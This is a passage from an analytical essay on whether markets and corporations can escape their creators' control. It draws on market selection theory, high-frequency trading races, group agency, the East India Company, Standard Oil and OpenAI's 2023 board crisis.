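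Economists have a more ambitious version of the argument, the market selection hypothesis, which holds that wealth moves from traders with wrong beliefs to traders with right ones until the right beliefs set prices. Paul Cootner, an early proponent, argued in 1964 that better forecasters would grow richer and so give their forecasts more weight in the market. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that selection favors the traders whose wealth is expected to grow fastest, who are not always the ones with the right beliefs.

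Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds. Over many tosses, wealth grows fastest for a bettor who follows the Kelly rule, which here means staking a fifth of their wealth on heads each time. This bettor's wealth typically grows by about 2% a toss. A second bettor also knows the true probability but stakes half of their wealth each time. Their wealth grows by 10% a toss on average, but a few extremely lucky runs account for that average, and in a typical run it shrinks by more than 3% a toss. A third bettor wrongly believes that the chance of heads is 55% and so stakes a tenth under the same rule. This bettor's wealth typically grows by about 1.5% a toss, so over many tosses they usually end up richer than the second bettor despite being wrong about the coin.

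In a market, the traders' own buying and selling sets the odds, but Blume and Easley found that the expected growth rate of a trader's share of wealth still determines who wins. Their result assumed fixed rules for how much traders save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose their savings and reached a conclusion closer to Cootner's, that among traders who care equally about the future, those with accurate forecasts end up with the wealth and drive out the rest.

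*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to a wide class of complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome. A trader who believes that the coin lands heads 55% of the time thinks 60% heads is practically impossible in a very long series of tosses, so they give up everything they would own in that case in return for more in cases they consider likely. When 60% of the tosses do come up heads, the trader who knew the odds owns everything.

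Differences in patience can reverse the outcome even in a complete market. In the coin example, a trader who believes in 55% heads will outlast one who knows the truth if the better-informed trader discounts the future by about half a percent more per toss. All real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets the hypothesis can fail for other reasons. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up an asset's price so far that rational traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This is the rational traders' best choice, but their share of the wealth dwindles to nothing as a result.

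Later work has added more exceptions. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that the hypothesis holds if there is an upper limit on the economy's resources or on traders' aversion to risk, but can't be extended much beyond those cases. Massari describes markets with infinitely many traders in which those with correct beliefs lose out but prices still become accurate. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model in which traders with limited reasoning can survive indefinitely, depending on their trading costs and on how they and other traders affect each other's profits.

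These theorems describe who has the wealth after an unlimited time, so even the favourable ones imply little about what happens within a trader's career. They also give no general reason to expect the surviving traders to be especially ruthless or clever, since they may simply be patient savers who make small bets.

### Choosing strategies by their past results

Trading firms try to speed up selection by testing strategies on historical prices, which is called backtesting. A computer can run thousands of variants of a strategy through ten years of prices overnight, and the firm then trades the best one. This looks like powerful selection, since picking one variant out of 1,024 supplies ten bits of information.

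But those bits may describe accidents in the historical prices. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless and unrelated strategies on four years of data, the best will typically show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. A ratio of 1 is good by Farmer's standard, and 2 is excellent. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proved that fairly few attempts can produce impressive simulated results. It added that investors usually cannot correct for this, because analysts rarely report how many variants they tried.

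*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their results on at least six months of later market data, which the designers could not have seen. People had written the algorithms on Quantopian, an online platform for designing and testing trading strategies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more often a designer had backtested an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

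Selection requires a trait that lasts, and the past profit of these algorithms barely predicted their later profit. Wiecki and colleagues found that some other features of a backtest, such as volatility, were more informative, so a careful firm could do better than choosing the highest past return. Professional firms also have more data than the users of a public website and stronger reasons to avoid fooling themselves. But repeated testing makes a strategy fit past prices more closely whether or not it will make money, and a firm that relies on backtests alone may end up with a complicated strategy fitted mostly to noise in those prices.

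### Selection for speed

Selection should be strongest in high-frequency trading, where the winning trait is easy to identify as speed. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share in London at £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest firm wins. Economists call the profit from being first "latency arbitrage", where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

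Ordinary market data show only who won such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the London Stock Exchange's record of messages, which includes failed attempts to trade or cancel. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume.

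At that rate, luck matters little. London's trading day lasts eight and a half hours, which allows about 500 races in each share. A firm that entered all of them and won 55% would end the day more than two standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. This is consistent with slower firms having given up, but the high cost of fast equipment could also have kept the number of firms small from the start. The data cover only 43 days, so they cannot show which firms had already left the race.

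The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Together, the races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or £50 on a £1 million trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) found that competition had reduced neither the size nor the frequency of these opportunities and had only raised the speed needed to capture them. Farmer's model, by contrast, might suggest that competition would make them disappear. Each firm has to spend more to keep its place in a contest that no single firm set out to create.

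Selection for speed is strong because of a rule that people chose and that an exchange or a regulator could rewrite. Cramton and colleagues blame the practice of processing orders one at a time and propose that exchanges collect them and hold an auction, for instance every tenth of a second. An advantage of a few millionths of a second would then rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs without latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%.

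### What traders design, copy and switch off

The firms in these races became fast by hiring engineers, buying equipment and measuring the results, not through random variation. Farmer, whose theory depends on the comparison with biology, says that financial innovation differs from mutation because people look for new strategies when they need them. The designer's skill also matters. Guecioueur (2023) compared trading programs designed by experienced and inexperienced investors. The inexperienced investors' programs reacted strongly to familiar information and only weakly to information that predicted prices, while the experienced investors' programs traded on the predictive information.

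Copying is mostly deliberate too. A firm can run exact copies of a program on twenty exchanges, but Farmer notes that good traders go to great lengths to keep their strategies secret. Rivals therefore copy strategies poorly, because they have to guess at them from trades or hire someone who knows them. A firm may also choose not to grow. Successful fund managers sometimes refuse new money because they know that a larger fund would earn less, so the most profitable strategy does not always spread furthest.

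When a strategy loses money, a person usually decides what happens next. Suppose a high-frequency program loses money for two weeks and its owner switches it off. The losses came from the market, but the owner decided that two weeks was long enough and could have chosen one week or ten. A programmer may then repair the program and restart it, which has no close parallel in natural selection. A strategy is shut down without its owner's consent only when the money runs out or when lenders or investors withdraw it, and withdrawing money is also somebody's decision.

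Deliberate choices can still produce an outcome nobody wants. *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading* describes simulated traders who could forecast prices from a share's underlying value, from patterns in past prices (technical trading), or from both. Each trader earned more by using price patterns, whatever the others did. But when all of them did so, prices became less stable, forecasts became less accurate, and everyone earned less than if nobody had used the patterns. This happened because the traders responded to their incentives, without any strategy having to die out or multiply.

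Prediction Company came closer to selection without design. Farmer writes that its investment strategy was "based completely on evolving automata", programs that the company developed through trial and error on historical data. This kind of search, like the training of more recent trading programs, can find a strategy that nobody wrote out or fully understands. But the company's staff still had to choose the data and decide what counted as success.

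## Whose aims a firm pursues, and what would count as escape

A firm could have aims of its own even if selection did not produce them. Some philosophers have argued that firms do, based on how organisations make decisions rather than on competition.

### When a group counts as an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* treats Peter French as the central early figure in this debate. In 1979, French argued that firms act intentionally because they have internal decision structures, which consist of a chart of who answers to whom and rules about when a person's act counts as the company's. If a purchasing manager orders $2 million of steel and the rules allow it, the company has bought the steel, whereas a car the manager buys for family use is a personal purchase. French originally called firms full moral persons. By 1995 he had withdrawn the word "person", but he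 still thought they were agents.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an agent has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. A firm's beliefs might be the sales forecasts its board has adopted, and its goals might be the board's targets, while its staff carry out the actions. List also uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. List thinks that firms and states pass, but that pedestrians on a street do not, and neither do workers on strike, because the strikers' own aims already explain the strike.

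A bakery whose three owners all want to sell bread could pass this test without having any aim that its owners lack. A firm pursues ends of its own only if its aims differ from those of its members. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit argue that ordinary voting can create such a difference.

### How a board can adopt a view that most directors reject

The argument rests on what Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the discursive dilemma, which generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Three directors might agree, for example, that their firm should close a factory if and only if the factory will keep losing money and the firm can afford to close it.

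| Director | Will it keep losing money? | Can the firm afford to close it? | Should the firm close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | No | No |
| Baker | No | Yes | No |
| Clark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on closure, the factory stays open by two votes to one. If they instead vote on each of the two questions and apply their own rule to the results, it closes, even though two of the three think it should stay open and none of them has reasoned badly.

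When a group votes separately on three conditions, it can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit imagines workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition still passes by two votes to one.

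Pettit concludes that a group can follow its members' majority view on every question or keep its own views consistent, but cannot be sure of doing both. How often the two conflict depends on how much the members disagree. If the three directors answered the two factory questions by tossing coins, the conflict shown in the table would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. For a very large board, the figure approaches 25%. Directors who have read the same reports should agree more often than coin tosses do, which would make the conflict rarer.

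Boards seldom vote on all the premises of a decision at one meeting, but Pettit points out that the same problem can build up over time. Say that in January, Adams and Clark outvote Baker and rule out new borrowing. In March, Baker and Clark outvote Adams and raise the dividend. By June, the firm can keep both commitments only by cutting research. Adams would rather cancel the dividend and Baker would rather borrow, so two of the three directors oppose the cut that the board's earlier votes require. So even without selection, a firm can arrive at a policy that most of its directors dislike.

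However, the directors can anticipate this outcome, or notice it afterwards and reopen any of the three votes. If Adams expects an honest answer about the factory's losses to lead to its closure, Adams can answer "no", and the factory stays open. The minutes will then record a belief about the losses that most directors do not hold. Critics of group agency argue that only the individuals' strategies explain such a result. This is a good objection for three people in a room, but in a company of 100,000, few employees can foresee how their own report or forecast will affect the final decision, so they have less opportunity to steer it.

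### Whether a firm's aims are only shorthand

Another view is that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is just shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that corporations cannot be responsible for their actions because their members bring those actions about. Incentives and rules can explain what the members' intentions do not. If a bank pays its staff for each loan they make, they will make too many bad loans, and we can explain this without saying that the bank wanted bad loans.

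List replies that economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by treating them as rational agents. If our best theories require some property, List argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking it is real, as we do with gravity. This reply relies too heavily on the theories, because an assumption such as Friedman's, that firms behave as if they maximise profit, can be useful without being true.

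Still, talk of a company's aims does explain some things. A company's decision to enter the Indian market predicts years of hiring, leasing and lobbying, even after the people who made the decision have left. It predicts this better than a list of what 5,000 employees privately want would. The view doesn't require anything mysterious, since List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Philosophers still disagree about it. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions.

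We can judge whether a firm has escaped its creators partly by what happens when the people in it change. If new managers can drop an aim and keep their jobs, the aim was their predecessors'. If the directors would dismiss any manager who dropped it, and the shareholders would replace any director who objected to the dismissal, the aim depends more on this arrangement than on any one person. Kuipers thinks large companies are like this. In his account, even a founder stays in charge only while their actions seem to fit the corporation's goals, and internal checks stop any individual from changing its priorities much. This account would require large companies to have fairly stable goals.

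### Profit, managers and the people a firm needs

Profit is the obvious candidate for a stable goal. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. A Delaware court applied similar reasoning in 2010 to the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had put their company's culture ahead of its value to a shareholder, eBay. Kuipers nonetheless concludes that American directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this as good for shareholders in the long run. This is usually easy because courts presume that directors act in the company's interest. The law is strictest when the sale of a company is inevitable, because the board must then get the highest price.

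Managers may also prefer their own interests to the shareholders'. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this problem famous in 1932, when they described how ownership had separated from control in large American corporations. Suppose a company wastes $10 million on a private jet. A chief executive who owns 1% of the company loses $100,000 but gets the use of the jet. A shareholder with 0.01% loses $1,000, which is not worth a legal fight, so thousands of shareholders may all object and still do nothing. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) summarises this tradition as holding that managers who do not own the company often make decisions that reduce its value.

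Wasserman also draws on the older idea that an organisation is a coalition of people who contribute money, work or skills in return for something they want. Those who supply what the organisation most needs can demand a say in running it. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five seats on its board within about two years. The board then replaced Cirne with a chief executive who had more business experience, and Wily was sold for $375 million in 2006. The founder of Steria, a computer services company, refused outside investment to stay independent and remained in charge, but the company grew much more slowly.

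Wasserman found the same pattern in surveys of 6,130 American startups from 2005 to 2012. Founders could control neither the board nor the chief executive's job, one of them, or both. Each additional level of control was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation. To rule out fixed differences between companies, Wasserman compared responses from the same company in different years. But founders may lose control because their company has become promising and can attract demanding investors, so giving up control may not be what makes it valuable.

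Nearly everyone in these coalitions needs the firm to bring in revenue, since nobody gets paid otherwise. They disagree about what to do with the money and how much of it to give up for independence, growth or a quiet life. So a firm reliably tries to stay in business, at least while its members gain from it, but its other aims depend on who has the most bargaining power and can change when that power shifts. This is a much weaker kind of agency than the five-step argument requires.

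### Whether a market is an agent

A single trading program can meet List's three conditions in a simple way. It estimates a share's value, has a target, and sends orders to reach that target. A population of such programs has no equivalent of a board. If one program values a share at $10 and another at $11, no procedure combines these estimates into a shared view that the population acts on. The programs' aims also conflict, because a high-frequency trader who wins a race to trade first profits from a slower trader's loss.

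The population of trading programs fails the test for group agency, at least when its members only react to prices, though the firms that own the programs may be group agents, and so may the exchange. Prices combine many traders' information, which might look like a belief, and wealth in the simulated market with three strategies tended to move towards a balance point, which might look like a goal. But a marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl also rolls back, and we can predict this without supposing that it wants to. Likewise, the two multipliers explained the price of the fly book, and supposing a desire for a high price would not have improved the explanation.

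### Three grades of escape

"Escaping human intent" can mean several things, and the weaker meanings are common:

- **Unplanned:** nobody chose the behaviour.
- **Unwanted:** the creators object to it.
- **Uncorrectable:** the creators cannot stop it, even if they act together and use every power they have.

A full escape would need to meet all three of these conditions, but behaviour can meet one without the others. The price of bread is mostly unplanned, and few people object to having markets set it. A chief executive who secretly falsifies the accounts acts against the shareholders' wishes, but the fraud is entirely planned.

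Whether creators can stop something is often a matter of degree, so it is more informative to ask what the consequences of stopping would be than to expect a yes or no. Shareholders who could end a practice but prefer the profits have lost no power. A government that could close a bank only by causing a depression still has the legal power to do it, but in practice it has lost much of its control.

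Disempowerment is the creators' lasting loss of the ability to direct, change or end what they made. It can happen even when they like the results. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved the sale his successor did, but he still had no power to run the company. A trading program that its owner cannot switch off for half an hour is uncorrectable for that time, but it does not disempower anyone because the loss is temporary.

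### Traffic jams, dismissed founders and harmful products

Traffic jams are unplanned and unwanted, and no driver can end one. If 2,200 cars arrive in an hour at a road that can carry 2,000 an hour, 200 cars are waiting by the end of the hour, and the last faces a delay of six minutes. But a road authority could correct the problem by charging a toll at busy times or using traffic lights to limit how many cars enter. Nobody gains power from the jam. Many complaints that a market is out of control describe a similar problem, which an institution could correct even though no individual can.

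The dismissal of a founder is almost the reverse, because the founder really does lose power, but it is clear who took it. Wasserman (2012) reports in *When Founders are Replaced* that half of the founders in his data had been replaced as chief executive a little over four years after founding their companies. Boards initiated 73% of these changes, so they had removed more than a third of all the founders by then. Among companies that had raised three rounds of investment, 52% of founders had been replaced. Founders who succeeded in finishing a product or raising money were more likely to be dismissed, because these successes brought in new owners and created problems that the founders were less suited to solve.

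The founder does not want to be replaced and usually cannot reverse the decision, but the directors intend it. They decide that the founder should go and choose a successor, and they have seats on the board because the founder accepted investors' money. Founders also often keep some of what they had. Wasserman notes elsewhere that many stay at the firm and that founder-CEOs tend to own large stakes. Kuipers compares the politics behind Steve Jobs's removal from Apple to the competing signals between neurons that settle a decision in a brain. But unlike neurons, the people who removed Jobs had opinions about who should run Apple.

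A harder case is a firm that keeps selling a harmful product although every employee dislikes it. Suppose the firm and its only rival each earn $10 million a year from the product, and if either stopped selling it, its customers would switch to the other. Withdrawing the product would cost the firm $10 million a year and prevent no harm. Both firms therefore keep selling it, even though everyone at both might prefer a world without it.

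The sales are planned, since someone approves the budget each year. The firm's creators may also want them, since the shareholders may be happy with the profits. Employees who object are not the firm's creators, though their objection matters for other reasons. The board can stop the firm's own sales at any time, but stopping the harm would take a law or an agreement between the two firms.

The excuse that a rival would sell the product anyway also needs checking. The rival might not be able to expand, or some customers might give the product up. Even if the rival took all the sales, the weak link between profit and growth in the French and Italian data suggests that many firms could survive losing some profit. The excuse is more convincing where selection is strong. A high-frequency trading firm that chose to be slower than its rivals would lose most of its races the same day.

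If the two firms used their profits to block a law against the product, citizens and legislators would lose a power to correct the firms, and the loss might last. But the firms' lobbyists and directors would have planned it, so it would still be some people using companies to overpower others.

### A test for historical cases

Historical cases of companies that grew too powerful call for three questions.

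Determining who has lost the power to correct a company or program requires first listing the powers its creators had, such as dismissing managers, withholding money, revoking a charter or switching off the program. The best evidence that they lost these powers is that they tried to use them and failed. A state that never tried to restrain a company may still have had the power to do so, but held back because it liked the tax revenue.

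Sometimes nobody gains the power that others lose, as in a traffic jam, which is a coordination problem. When particular people do gain it, they may be the company's managers, its investors or politicians it has paid. The East India Company had shareholders, directors in London and officers in India, so power could move among these groups without the Company itself gaining any.

A person was steering a company if they understood roughly where it was heading, could have changed its course, and chose not to. Letters and minutes can show what people knew, but what happened after they left is often better evidence of whether they were steering. They probably were if the company changed direction under new leaders. If it kept to the same course despite new leaders who tried to change it, and against the wishes of its owners and the state, the idea that it had an aim of its own becomes much more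 plausible.

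## Corporations that overpowered their creators, and how they were restrained

The English East India Company is the standard example of a company that outgrew its creators. Its directors met three times a week in London and its shareholders every quarter. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, used the records of 16,740 of these meetings, held between 1678 and 1795. These records are good evidence of what the people in charge wanted while their trading company was becoming the ruler of Bengal.

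### A trading company with the powers of a state

Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600. The charter gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia and let them make laws and punish offenders, as long as their laws did not conflict with England's. Under later grants from the Crown, the Company could raise its own troops and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661. It took over Bombay in 1669 and could mint coins from 1677. European rulers often granted such powers because a ship took about five months to reach Asia and a company would pay for its own forts and soldiers.

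In 1682 the East India Company sued Thomas Sandys, a merchant who planned a voyage to Asia without its licence. The defence objected that such a company was a sort of republic. The judges upheld the monopoly, reasoning that the king had granted it and that he alone controlled foreign trade. Srivastava reports that about two years later the directors held that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England, Wales and the town of Berwick. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that it should care about tax revenue as much as trade, because revenue would make the Company a nation in India.

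The Company's directors let employees in Asia trade privately, so these employees worked both for themselves and for the Company (*How did the East India Company become the most powerful business*, Economic Sociology, 2014). Erikson argues in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014) that this private trade was a basic part of a decentralised organisation and in practice worked together with the monopoly. A captain who found a profitable port on private business could later carry the Company's goods there. But private trade also gave him reasons, unknown to anyone in London, to sail, bargain or pick a fight.

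### The conquest of Bengal

By the late 1720s, exports from Bengal made up 70% of the Company's trade. Bengal had a ruler, the nawab, who owed formal allegiance to the Mughal emperor in Delhi. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta and took the town. Robert Clive, a Company clerk turned soldier, recaptured it in January 1757. That June he defeated the nawab at Plassey with the help of Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who then took the throne.

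Clive received more than £200,000 from Mir Jafar, and later about £27,000 a year in rent that the Company paid on land near Calcutta. The directors stopped the rent payments in 1763 after a quarrel. A year later, with Bengal in turmoil, the shareholders wanted him back as governor, and the agreement for his return restored his rent.

In 1765, a year after the East India Company defeated his forces at Buxar, the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. About 10 million Bengalis, twice the population of England, now paid taxes to a company. Clive wrote that the Company must become the nawabs "in Fact, if not in Name". It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won more land to tax. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 troops and took in between £5 million and £6 million a year. By 1800 its army was larger than England's.

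### The price of a share in the revenue

In 1767 the East India Company's directors declared that the taxes of Bengal, unlike the profits of trade, were no concern of the public or the government. Lord Chatham, who had led Britain through most of the recent war with France, answered that Bengal belonged to the Crown. The two sides agreed that the Company would pay the state £400,000 a year, about 7% or 8% of the receipts that Clive described. Parliament put off deciding who owned Bengal, though it now had a financial interest in the decision.

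Some members of Parliament also owned the Company's shares, and men who had made fortunes in India bought their way into the House of Commons, where Clive had a seat. The state had been selling favours to the Company and its competitors for decades. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival company whose backers had offered the government a £2 million loan, and the two companies merged in 1709.

Drought and failed harvests caused a famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million. The Company's officials kept collecting the land tax, and Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that collections in 1771 had exceeded those of 1768.

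Even so, the Company ran out of money. Srivastava blames corruption, the cost of its wars, and Dutch smugglers who had taken over its tea sales in America. Its shares would fall from £284 in 1769 to less than half that by 1784. It could no longer make its annual payment to the state, and in 1772 it needed a rescue.

### How Parliament took control

Lord North, the prime minister, offered a loan of £1.5 million with conditions. The directors protested that Parliament was violating their "sacred rights", and at one point said they would rather refuse the money. But they had nowhere else to borrow that much, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act in 1773. The Act made Hastings governor-general, with authority over the Company's other Indian territories and a council of four that could outvote him. It also set up a supreme court in Calcutta, banned officials from trading privately or accepting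 gifts, and capped the dividend until the Company repaid the loan.

North made concessions, partly because the Company had friends in Parliament. He left the monopoly alone and did not press the state's claim to Bengal. Parliament also investigated Clive's fortune and cleared him.

The Act was weak in wartime. In June 1782 Parliament told the directors to remove Hastings, who had imprisoned the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August, but changed their minds in October, when Hastings was doing better in a war against the Marathas, then the strongest Indian power. In 1783 the Commons passed a bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Lords defeated the bill after George III made his opposition known, and the government fell.

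Pitt's India Act of 1784 succeeded by leaving more to the directors, who kept control of the trade and most appointments. A Board of Control, made up of six commissioners, supervised the Company's government of India and could overrule its political and military instructions. The Act also forbade the Company to pursue conquest, but the Company was slow to obey. The directors had already told Hastings to stay out of disputes between Indian rulers, or "Country Powers". In June 1784 he justified intervening in Delhi by arguing that the emperor's authority was too fragile to count as such a power.

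Hastings came home in 1785, and Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had once defended the Company's privileges, set out to impeach him. The trial in the House of Lords opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years. Burke read out Hastings's claim that the Company's rights over Benares came from Mughal custom and not from British law, and replied that no government had ever delegated absolute power to anyone. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. He had suffered years of expense and public accusation, but the people he had governed got nothing back. The trial's main effect was to make it normal for Company officials to answer to Parliament.

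After that, Parliament worked through the charter, which it renewed for 20 years at a time. Each renewal gave it a date on which the Company had to ask for something:

- In 1813 Parliament ended the monopoly of trade with India, apart from tea, and declared that the Crown was sovereign over the Company's territories. The Company kept its monopoly of trade with China.
- In 1833 it made the Company give up trade altogether. The Company went on governing India on Britain's behalf, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes.
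- In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers, the Government of India Act transferred its territories and army to the Crown.
- In 1874 the state bought out the remaining shareholders and dissolved the Company.

By 1833, the East India Company had ruled an empire for nearly 70 years. That year Thomas Macaulay, a politician and later a Company official, called it "very strange" that a society of traders should do so (quoted in Stern, 2011, *The Company-State*).

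### Who was steering the Company

One reading of this history is that the Company had escaped its directors. Officials in Calcutta waited about ten months for an answer to a question, long enough to start and finish a war. Employees had private businesses to protect, and Hastings could reinterpret an instruction before anyone could correct him. The directors had dismissed their entire council in Bengal in 1732, but in 1782 they could not bring themselves to remove Hastings. In this reading, the decentralisation that Erikson describes made the Company both successful and hard to command.

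A second interpretation is that individuals like Clive used the Company to get rich, with an army that someone else paid for. Clive wanted money and got it. He knew where the Company was heading because he was pushing it there, and he told Parliament so.

Stern's work weakens both readings as complete explanations. According to a review in Reviews in History, he provides evidence that the ideas and structures behind territorial expansion existed well before Plassey, contrary to the older view that the Company became an imperial power hesitantly and almost without noticing. The letters of the 1680s fit this. The directors in London had wanted revenue and a state of their own for 70 years before Clive supplied them. Srivastava adds that after 1757 the directors adopted Clive's view that the Company ruled by its own right. Clive went further than the directors could have planned in detail, but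 in a direction they had chosen.

The ambition behind the Company's conquests probably did not depend on the Company, since Britain went on ruling India for 89 years after the Crown replaced it in 1858. The best evidence that the Company had an aim of its own is that it kept conquering while directors, governors and ministers came and went. It fought Mysore, a kingdom in southern India, in 1789 and again in 1798, even though the law had banned conquest in 1784. But from the mid-1780s ministers had a large say in who governed India, and the governors-general they helped choose fought these later wars with the government's knowledge.

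Competition does not explain much of it either. In 1691 the directors cited the Dutch East India Company as a model of a company that lived on local taxes, but they were deliberately copying a successful rival. Their monopoly kept other English firms out, which left few competing firms for selection to act on.

### Who lost power

Britain's Parliament lost control of the East India Company for a while. It tried to claim the Company's revenues in 1767, to remove Hastings in 1782 and to take over the Company in 1783, and each time it failed or settled for less. The test for historical cases requires this kind of evidence. But by 1784 Parliament had a board that could overrule the directors, and it later took away the Company's monopoly, then its trade and finally its territory. Counted from 1767, the loss of control lasted less than 20 years, so it was not the lasting loss that defines disempowerment.

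The shareholders lost money when the shares fell, but they kept their votes and their dividends. The directors fared worst among the Company's British creators, because they could not control their employees and then lost their independence to the state.

The emperor's case is closer to the argument's fourth premise. Mughal rulers did not found the Company, but it traded in India with their permission, and in the 1690s it still needed that permission. An emperor licensed its trade in Bengal in 1717. In 1765 another emperor signed Bengal's taxes over to the Company, and neither he nor his successors recovered them. The emperors could no longer direct or expel the company they had let in.

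The people of Bengal lost far more than any of the East India Company's creators, but a definition that counts only creators' losses leaves them out. They had not chartered the Company, bought its shares or elected anyone who could vote on its future. They gained no control over the Company when Parliament regained it, and after 1858 the Crown ruled them from London in the Company's place.

### Standard Oil and the choice of state

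Standard Oil, by contrast, was always under its founder's control. John D. Rockefeller and his partners set up the company in Ohio in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. It bought rivals, or undercut them using secret discounts from the railways. Ohio law did not let a company own shares in companies elsewhere, so in 1882 Rockefeller's lawyers created a trust. The shareholders of about 40 companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business.

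Ohio's attorney general sued, and in 1892 the state's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust. New Jersey had meanwhile changed its law to let one company own others. Rockefeller's group had moved the shares into a New Jersey company by 1899 and carried on much as before. Ohio had created the original company and won its case, but the owners could get a charter from another state. The East India Company's directors never had this option, because only Parliament could renew their monopoly.

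Only national law could reach the whole of Standard Oil's business. The Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, banned combinations that restrained trade and attempts to monopolise it. The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. By then, new oil fields and competitors had cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about two-thirds. Rockefeller kept his shares in all the companies, and their rising price made him richer.

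Rockefeller's company acted as he intended. Refiners, customers and, for a time, the states lost out because a capable owner was using it to gain power over a market.

### Whether companies can shape the laws that restrain them

Every restraint described so far required a legislature or a court to act against a rich company. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined how often the United States government still does what rich interests oppose. They compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 with surveys of Americans at different incomes and the positions of powerful lobby groups. They later summarized the result on Election Law Blog, writing that economic elites and interest groups can shape policy, while less well-off Americans have essentially no influence. The estimated effect of business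 groups' positions was nearly twice that of the positions of mass-membership groups such as unions.

Critics have concentrated on the comparison between rich and average citizens. Because the two groups mostly want the same things, a statistical model can estimate their separate influence only from the few cases where they differ, and it can easily attribute to one group influence that belongs to both. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used a simulation to argue that Gilens and Page's method badly underestimates the influence of people with middle incomes. Gilens and Page published a reply disputing this.

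In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien simply counted how often the rich got their way when they disagreed with the middle class. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and the rich got their way on 53% of them, or about 98. An even split would give 92 or 93, so the difference could easily be chance.

These criticisms do much less to weaken the finding about business groups, whose positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted. The weakness of that finding is instead that lobbyists may choose issues where they expect to win, which would make them look more powerful than they are.

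Washington Monthly (2016), reviewing the dispute, noted that the data show that the rich are particularly able to veto change. A company needs only this kind of influence to avoid restraint. The East India Company's friends never persuaded Parliament to recognise it as sovereign, but they got North to drop the question.

### Binding a company to its founders' purpose

Some founders have tried to prevent the problem by giving control to people who do not profit from the business. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a profit-making arm, the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

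He returned four days later, after nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and investors had pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety, so this was not simply a contest between purpose and profit.

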